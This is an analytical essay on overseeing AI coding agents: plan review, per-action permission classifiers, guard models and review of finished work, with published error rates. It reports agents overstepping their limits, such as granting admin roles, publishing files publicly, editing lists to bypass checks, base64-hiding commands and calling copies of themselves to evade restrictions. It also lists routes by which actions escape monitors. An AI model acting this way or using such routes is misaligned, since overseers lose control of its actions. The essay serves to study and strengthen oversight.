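Most agents don't work from a fixed plan, which is much of what makes them useful. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and draw a chart. Its plan names an address on the service, but the service returns a message that this address no longer exists. An agent that can change its plan reads the new documentation and switches to the replacement, while one confined to its original plan repeats the failed call or gives up.

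The planner could have prepared a branch for that error, but nobody can list every error in advance. Debugging is even harder to plan, because the tests may fail in a new way after each fix. A reviewer who approves "run the tests, read the failures, fix the code" is approving a general method and learns almost nothing about the edits the agent will make.

Plans can also omit the details that decide whether a step is safe. Xiang and colleagues use an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to invite a new colleague to the company's chat service. Her details are in a message from Bob to Alice. Before the agent opens the message, the most specific plan it can honestly write is "invite the person Bob names". If someone has altered the message, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still invite the wrong person.

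Huang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by formally defining a plan as a complete sequence of tool calls. Their benchmark therefore measures how well a guard judges a complete plan, not how often a real agent has one. AgentDojo hardly tests the problem either, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way, according to Xiang and colleagues. A fixed-plan design can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still struggle with debugging.

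### Reviewing changes and checking actions against the plan

Defenders of plan review can answer that approval can happen more than once. Xiang and colleagues propose a system in which the agent may revise its plan, but an approver examines each revision before the agent acts on it. Along with the plan, the system writes a policy stating what the agent may do, and a separate enforcer checks every action against that policy. If the billing service has moved, the agent asks to replace the old address with the new one, and the approver decides whether the new address belongs to the task.

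Revising the plan reopens a route for prompt injection, because text from a web page can now influence it. Xiang and colleagues therefore propose showing the approver only a structured description of the proposed change, not the raw text. An attacker would then have to produce a change that looks reasonable in itself, which is harder than planting a persuasive paragraph. Their position paper does not measure how many attacks this would stop or how many useful revisions it would block.

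The reply is sound, but it sacrifices some of the appeal of plan review. A debugging agent may change course after every few commands. If each change needs approval, reviews happen almost as often as they would if every action were checked, and a human reviewer might soon approve revisions without reading them. If only large changes need approval, somebody has to define "large", and an agent could still move far from the approved plan through a series of small changes.

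The more specific the approved plan is, the less work remains for the enforcer. If the plan names fourteen branches to delete, a few lines of ordinary code can block the deletion of a fifteenth. If the plan is only "delete inactive branches", the enforcer has to determine whether each branch is inactive and whether the user would want it deleted, which requires nearly everything a full action check needs.

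## The case for checking each action before it runs

An agent that misreads a request or writes a reckless plan does no harm until it runs a tool call. Just before the call runs, a checker can read the exact command, its target and its arguments. If the approved plan was vague, specific actions such as deletions still have to be judged at this point.

The details of the operation an agent finally runs may differ a good deal from what the user asked for. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe an agent turning a request into a goal, then a plan, and finally an operation with a recipient and an amount filled in. Conditions can change along the way. For instance, the payment may have changed since a person approved it. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, would therefore judge the fully specified operation at the last point where anyone can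 still refuse it.

Inside Anthropic, an action check blocked two of Claude's actions that a plan review would probably have missed. In the first case, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A plan that said "grant billing access" would have looked fine. In the second, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan probably wouldn't have listed that step, because it was a response to the failed upload.

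An action check can stop a harmful command without determining the agent's motive. But it must determine whether the user allowed the action, which is much harder than recognizing a dangerous command.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented action check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

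Claude Code runs many calls without sending them to its classifier, the guard model that decides whether to block a call. These include file reads and searches, which change nothing, and most edits inside the project. Calls that the user has allowed through a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter, also skip the classifier. Claude Code ignores rules that would permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command. The classifier judges the remaining calls, which include shell commands, web requests, file changes outside the project and the launch of subagents (helper agents that take on part of the task).

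The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. Users can edit the three parts of the prompt that define what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. By default, the classifier trusts only the current code repository and has more than twenty blocking rules, against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and pushing changes straight to the main version of the code. Under the prompt, the classifier must judge a command by what it would actually do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

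The classifier judges each call in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the call, it runs. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons before it decides.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. The agent's messages could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

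Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The agent still reads every tool result, so a separate scanner checks the results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds any.

Relying on the user's messages also makes the classifier defer to the user. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access various agent defenses leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call requested in the user's message but denied some when the instruction was in the system prompt instead. Auto mode is therefore likely to block fewer harmful actions when a malicious employee requests them than when an agent takes them on its own initiative. Anthropic limits this deference with "hard deny" rules, which block actions such as sending secrets outside the company even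 if the user asks for them.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without evading the decision, so a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user, or the run ends if no user is present.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

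| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Using the fast filter alone would avoid those extra misses, but it would block about one harmless call in twelve.

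The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed only 11% of dangerous commands, but these were planted and clearly dangerous.

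In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes). That request doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but the classifier might treat it as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

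The company says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every command.

### Red-team tests in August 2026

Anthropic arranged two further tests with outside companies and published the results in August 2026. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command might destroy.

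Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is credible because the test included unseen attacks, but the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, where agents behave much less maliciously.

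Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models without auto mode.

OpenAI's results in the same test are better evidence that action checks work. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex ran with full access and 5.83% succeeded when it ran with Auto-review, OpenAI's action check. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before these results came out.

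### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond these limits, not what the agent does within them. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, lists several kinds of request, including blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. In the branch cleanup, the agent would have needed the network to delete anything from the shared server, so Auto-review would have judged the command.

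The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a materially safer path or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer judges the retry too.

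Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report its recall on three test sets.

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The figure for prompt injections covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI's team attributes the drop mainly to cases that were not serious enough to block. In the MonitoringBench figure, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. Auto-review's result in the first row is not directly comparable to auto mode's 83% catch rate for overeager actions, because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions and OpenAI's were synthetic.

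Trębacz and colleagues report that their red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. They also warn against relying on it to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make its request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. Auto-review judges only a small share of all actions, and its recall doesn't apply to the rest.

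### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst published result for auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named a single item, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to touch, and the researchers placed forbidden items right beside permitted ones.

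The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second Claude model compared each action with the answer key. A person rechecked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Judged by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

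The last row exists because the researchers kept the lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list, and auto mode doesn't check such edits. Editing a local list would not delete anything from a real storage service, so the test exaggerates this danger. But some projects do keep important settings in project files, and version control may not help much if a change takes effect before anyone looks at it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later version of Claude Code in October 2026 and found that such edits still went unchecked.

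Leaving out the file edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%. On these tasks, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so whether it blocked an action was almost unrelated to whether the action was allowed. The classifier seems to have responded to how risky a command looked. When the task involved production systems or other shared resources, auto mode blocked 34.8% of safe actions, up from 9.2%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier is better at spotting danger than at judging consent.

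The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference. In some requests, the user wrote "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", but colleagues' jobs were still off limits in the answer key. Ji and colleagues say that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% describe different workloads and don't contradict each other. Ordinary users presumably make fewer requests this ambiguous, although "clean up old branches" is a similar one.

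### Stating the limits of a request

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that shows how much the missing instructions mattered. It ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. It counted only actions that reached each product's checker, so its figures exclude unchecked file edits. During the runs, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

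Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. A checker can't enforce a rule nobody has written down, although it could stop and ask.

The researchers then added one statement to each request to specify the permitted environment, the owner and usually the software component. They had the checkers review the recorded actions again, with and without that statement.

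| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a checker stricter or more lenient. Using a stronger model without stating the limits did not help. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Verdicts also varied when the same actions were checked again. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

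These results bear on Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its checker. In tests of several models using the same procedure, adding tool results to the original requests did not reduce misses overall. Once the user's limits were explicit, adding them cut misses from 9% to 2%, so hiding tool results matters mainly after the limits are stated. The effect was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier tool result shows whose job it is. Yang and colleagues did not test hostile text in the checker's input, so this comparison does not measure the benefit of hiding such text.

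Some errors persisted even when the limits were clear. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorized each action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 actions low on authorization and medium on risk but approved 16 of them, usually commenting that the effect was small or reversible.

The result that most weakens the case for action checks came when the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated in the request. No agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the checker had nothing to catch. However, the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and a real user would forget some limits and not know about others.

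### Guard models trained to judge single actions

Auto mode and Auto-review use general models with detailed instructions. Some researchers instead train small guard models specifically to judge tool calls. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard, with about 7 billion parameters, on labeled steps from agent runs. Before each call, it reads the history and judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to an attack, and whether the action is safe. Each judgment counts for a third of the reward in training.

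They tested it on 868 safe and 352 unsafe steps from AgentDojo, which was not in the training data. The published accuracy and recall imply these error rates:

| Guard | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 4% |
| Safiron | 56% | 23% |
| TS-Guard | 89% | 7% |

GPT-4o caught every harmful step mainly because it flagged steps too readily. Once a prompt injection appeared anywhere in the history, models like it tended to flag harmless steps too. Safiron, which scored very well on complete plans, did poorly at checking individual actions, so a guard that reviews plans well may not check actions well.

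Mou and colleagues also compared two responses to a flagged call. With GPT-4o as the agent and no guard, 56% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks. Stopping the run whenever TS-Guard flagged a call cut successful attacks to 1%, but completed tasks fell to 21%. When the agent instead received the guard's explanation and could try again, about 1% of attacks succeeded and it completed 43% of the tasks. In another set of attacks, giving the agent the guard's full analysis instead of only a safety rating cut the success rate from 26% to 7%. These results are good evidence for returning a reason with each refusal, as both Claude Code and Codex do, though they come from an old agent model.

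A guard can also learn a false rule from its examples, such as "every call to a payment tool is dangerous." Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *StepGuard* with matched examples. They generate a run that goes wrong at a known step, keep everything before that step, and write two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. They also write a harmless task that uses the same tools.

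After ordinary training on such examples, their 4-billion-parameter guard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. They then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever group the guard was judging less accurately. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe cases and rose to 78.4% on safe ones, so the guard still flagged more than a fifth of the safe cases.

When StepGuard checked an agent's calls, 1.2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks. Averaged over the two, the guard reduced successful attacks by 77% and the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, it reduced the average score on harmful tasks from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the guard, and attackers who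 can experiment with a small public model might do considerably better.

### Fixed rules for tools and arguments

Some action checks decide without using a model. In *Progent* (2025), a policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on their arguments. A company could allow its payment tool only when the recipient is on an approved list and the amount is under $500. The same call always gets the same verdict, whatever planted text the agent has read.

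However, someone has to write the rules, and a company may have hundreds of pages of policy. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into rules automatically, then checks each call in microseconds. The checks rely only on facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never on the agent's own statements, so an agent can't change a basic-economy airline booking by claiming that the ticket is flexible.

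A consistent rule can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also checks tool calls against explicit rules, warns that passing its tests doesn't make a policy complete for every tool or workflow. In the branch cleanup, a rule against `git push origin --delete` would have stopped that command, but `git push origin :old-branch` also deletes a branch from the server without using `--delete`. Rules work best where the policy concerns a clear value, such as a payment limit, but they can't settle whether "clean up" included a colleague's branch.

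### Actions that never reach the check

The error rates above apply only to actions that reach the checker. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, studied how often actions fail to reach it. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which ones a check could cover from different positions.

| Position of the check | Paths always checked, out of 15 |
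|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its online tools | 1 |
| Permission system in the software around the model | 5 |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Checks outside the kernel miss five paths, even when a developer combines several checks. For example, an agent could get approval to start a background program, which can act an hour later without another tool call to trigger a second check. The agent could also give a job to the computer's scheduler, which runs it separately from the agent.

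To test the analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through two real agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, and compared each checker's log with a kernel record. Together, a permission system and a gateway checked every tool call but not the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and reading credentials.

Moving the check into the kernel still left some actions unchecked. ActPlane, the only product tested there, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. Kernel data also makes actions hard to judge, because it can show that a program opened a certain file but not which tool call or user request led to it.

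Toyoda and colleagues measured only four of the 15 paths and derived the rest from the designs. They didn't run Claude Code or Codex, and one of their examples is doubtful. They list Claude Code's file-editing tool among the operations that bypass the agent software's permission system, although in manual mode Claude Code asks the user before such edits. Their count also records only whether an action passed through a check, not whether the check made the right decision.

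A developer can close some of these paths instead of monitoring them. When the researchers blocked all direct network connections, two actions that had never passed through the gateway failed.

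## The case for reviewing finished work, and what code review shows

A developer who can cut off an agent's network access can also give the agent its own copy of everything the task needs and no access to the original. The agent can then delete files, break the program and start again, because its changes don't reach the original until someone reviews and accepts the result.

Software teams already review finished work. A programmer edits a private copy of the code, then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues every line that would change. If a colleague approves, the programmer merges the change into the main version. The colleague reads the change once, however many commands it took to produce, and can run the new code instead of guessing what it will do.

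Reviewing finished work suits the tasks that plan review handles worst. A debugging agent can try a dozen fixes, and the reviewer reads only the one that worked. A check on each action might have interrupted the agent over a file it deleted and restored a minute later.

The argument assumes that the agent's mistakes stay inside the copy until the review, and that reviewers notice them. For fifty years, researchers have studied how well programmers notice mistakes when they review code.

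### Fagan's inspections

The best-known early evidence comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out a formal procedure for about four people: a moderator, usually from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each person first studied the material alone. In the meeting, one person, usually the coder, talked through every piece of logic while the rest looked for errors. They noted each error and moved on without trying to fix it.

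Fagan's teams inspected only about 150 lines of operating-system code an hour, and he advised them to stop after two hours because they found fewer errors after that. By his figures, inspecting a thousand lines and fixing the errors took up to 100 hours of staff time.

At the insurer Aetna, two programmers used inspections on a program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, or 82% of the 46 per thousand found in total. Testing found the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with a forecast of 62. In one IBM systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

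However, these figures support reviewing both the design and the finished code. Fagan's teams inspected the detailed design before anyone wrote the code, then inspected the code, and the 82% covers both inspections. Each design statement would become three to ten instructions of code, so the design was far more specific than "find inactive branches and delete them". The percentages also leave out errors that nobody found.

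### Code review at Microsoft and Google

Few teams now hold such meetings. Reviewers usually read a small change in a web tool when it suits them. Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter kind of review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed and interviewed 17 people, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

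Among both the managers and the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for code review. Yet only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those pointed out small logic errors. Five were about security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

A count of comments isn't a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects the changes contained, and one comment about security can matter more than fifty about naming. But the interviews support the same conclusion. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part was understanding the change and the reason for it, and some admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. This is a concern when reviewing agents' work, because the person who requested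 a change may never have read the files the agent edited.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes an even lighter process at Google, drawing on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review finished in under four hours. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Google had introduced code review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand, and it seems to have kept that purpose. When 44 developers were surveyed about one of their recent changes, only two said the comments had found a bug, although all 44 considered code review valuable in general.

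Google's review speed depends on small changes, which received a first response in under an hour, while very large ones waited about five hours. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) also links smaller changes to faster first responses. Earlier studies cited by Sadowski and colleagues found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes grow.

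An agent can easily produce a change much larger than 24 lines, so a developer who relies on late review should have the agent split its work into small pull requests. This brings back some of the interruptions that late review was meant to avoid, since the agent may have to wait for one part to pass before it builds on it.

### Finding planted security flaws

Comments from real reviews can't show what the reviewers missed, so researchers have to plant flaws and count how many people find them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment of this kind with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same code change, which contained two security flaws. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, and the other was the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that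 attackers can break quickly.

Braz and colleagues assigned participants at random to four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Found the revealing error message | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

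Telling reviewers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the two flaws. Braz and colleagues found no statistically significant further benefit from the checklists, even though both included items that pointed to the flaws. More than half of the reviewers with the tailored checklist still missed the error message flaw.

The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, with little to lose if they missed something, so reviewers of their own team's software may do better. The effect of the instruction probably generalizes better than the exact percentages. A person who receives an agent's finished work without a specific question to answer will tend to check whether it does the job. Whoever assigns the review should also ask the reviewer to look for anything the agent changed that the task didn't require. Similar help benefited guard models in experiments by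 Yang and colleagues, where stating the limits of a request reduced errors far more than using a stronger model.

Giving the decision to a more senior or independent group may not help. Some companies require a board outside the team to approve changes before they go live. DORA, a research program on software delivery, studied this practice in a large survey for its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report. Respondents at organizations with such formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommended peer review backed by automated tests. The survey can't establish cause, since a company may set up a board because its changes keep failing. But the result fits the Microsoft interviews, because people outside the team usually know the code less well.

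### Whether late fixes cost more

Advocates of early review often argue that mistakes cost more to fix the longer they remain. Fagan put the difference at 10 to 100 times. Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* made the idea famous with a steeply rising curve, based on data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. If the same were true of agents, it would be a strong reason to correct a bad plan before the agent built on it.

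Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led to Boehm's book or his related work. The underlying data were not available. Later evidence was mixed. Participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much on large projects, but gave no raw data. At one NASA center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

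Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. They suggest that better programming tools may have reduced the extra effort that late fixes once required, since programmers in the 1970s worked with punch cards.

Their test was demanding because they defined a fix as "very much" harder only when it took more effort than the earlier phases combined. All 171 projects also used the same development method, which came from the employer of two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mostly records how teams work rather than changing it, but teams that log every defect may be unusually good at fixing them. The study is still good reason to doubt that late fixes always take much more effort.

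For a coding agent, this weakens one argument for plan review. If the agent builds the wrong feature in its own copy of the code, the user can discard the work and ask again, which takes some computing and a wait. But the study does little to weaken the safety argument for early review, because it measured the effort needed to fix errors, not the harm they did before they were fixed. A billing error might take a programmer ten minutes to correct, but by then a thousand customers may have received the wrong invoice.

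### AI reviewers

Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so companies increasingly have AI do the first review. OpenAI trained a version of its coding model to do this. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier AI reviewers usually read only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search the rest of the code and run it, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

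The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to keep false alarms low, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted to maximize the expected value of its comments, which they write roughly as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does as much harm to trust as losing another 20. A comment with a 70% chance of being right is worth 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. At a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not comment. But if the bug could expose a customer database, the possible saving is large enough to justify commenting on even a faint suspicion. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs is therefore likely to flag too few rare, serious dangers. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between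 missed problems and false alarms through written instructions.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself, and authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments. For comments on human-written pull requests, the figure is 53%. These figures show that the reviewer is useful, but they don't measure its recall, because they leave out the bugs it missed. The 46% isn't exactly its precision either, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

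The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so as a reviewer it could miss the same problems it missed as a writer. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. When they gave each review less compute, it missed more bugs, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

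### Review when agents write most of the code

A company that adopts coding agents may keep its code review rules while the reviews themselves change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

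Output per developer roughly doubled. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
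| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Programmers did not later revert a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. When people did review AI-written changes, they didn't just approve them. In a comparison of changes by the same developer in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

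Reverts are a crude measure of safety, so I would be slow to conclude from them that the company had been doing more human review than it needed.

People don't revert harmful changes they haven't noticed, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show whether the remaining reviewers would catch a rare, dangerous change.

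Results from public code are similar. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, reports that programmers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes. Code from the five agents studied was also less likely than human code to contain warning signs of poor security, such as passwords written into the program. These agents are now old, and programmers may have given them easier tasks.

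Human-written changes also go unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged, on average, 34.5% of their agent-written changes and 30.5% of their human-written ones with no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a wider gap in open-source AI projects. The rate of review by someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use, although the gap vanished after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

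*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. The projects first relied on human reviewers, then added language models that comment on changes, and later added agents that can explore the code and run tools. Among projects that adopted agents quickly, review time fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines.

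Zhong and colleagues also counted "review smells", which are signs of a weak process, such as an oversized change or a missing description. Between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one, compared with 78% to 94% of those where an AI reviewer took part. Most of the difference comes from a smell called "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that switches on one AI reviewer for every change will have this smell automatically, so the difference looks worse than it is. They did not measure how many defects got through.

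The human reviewers' behavior is more troubling. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, an agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. Zhong and colleagues quote a reviewer who wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the change. That may be sensible for a small bug fix, but the person mostly reviewed the agent's account of the work.

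### Reviewing the record as well as the result

A pull request shows what the agent wants to add to the project, but not everything the agent did during the task. An agent could upload a private file to a public website and still submit a faultless change that completes the task.

Catching such behavior requires reviewing the record of the run. OpenAI does this for the coding agents its staff use. In 2026 it reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. After the agent has acted, the monitor reads everything the agent saw and did in the session, including its tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI aims to get the more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

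The monitor caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. Some agents encoded commands in base64, which hides them from simple filters. After an automated process had asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with instructions to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI mostly saw agents that were too eager to finish a task, and it had found no case of sabotage or scheming.

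These findings are a good argument for reading the record, since a reviewer who saw only the finished code would probably have missed most of this behavior. They are weaker evidence of how much the monitor misses. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with other cases, but employees report only what they notice. An agent that deliberately tried to deceive the monitor would be a harder test. A monitor that reads everything the agent read is also exposed to any hostile text in it.

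Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation and leaves time to cancel a stolen password or warn a colleague, but it is too slow to stop an upload, which takes seconds. OpenAI can still use the case to change the agent's permissions or training before the next run. This helps later users, but the uploaded file is already public.

### Actions that cannot wait for a merge

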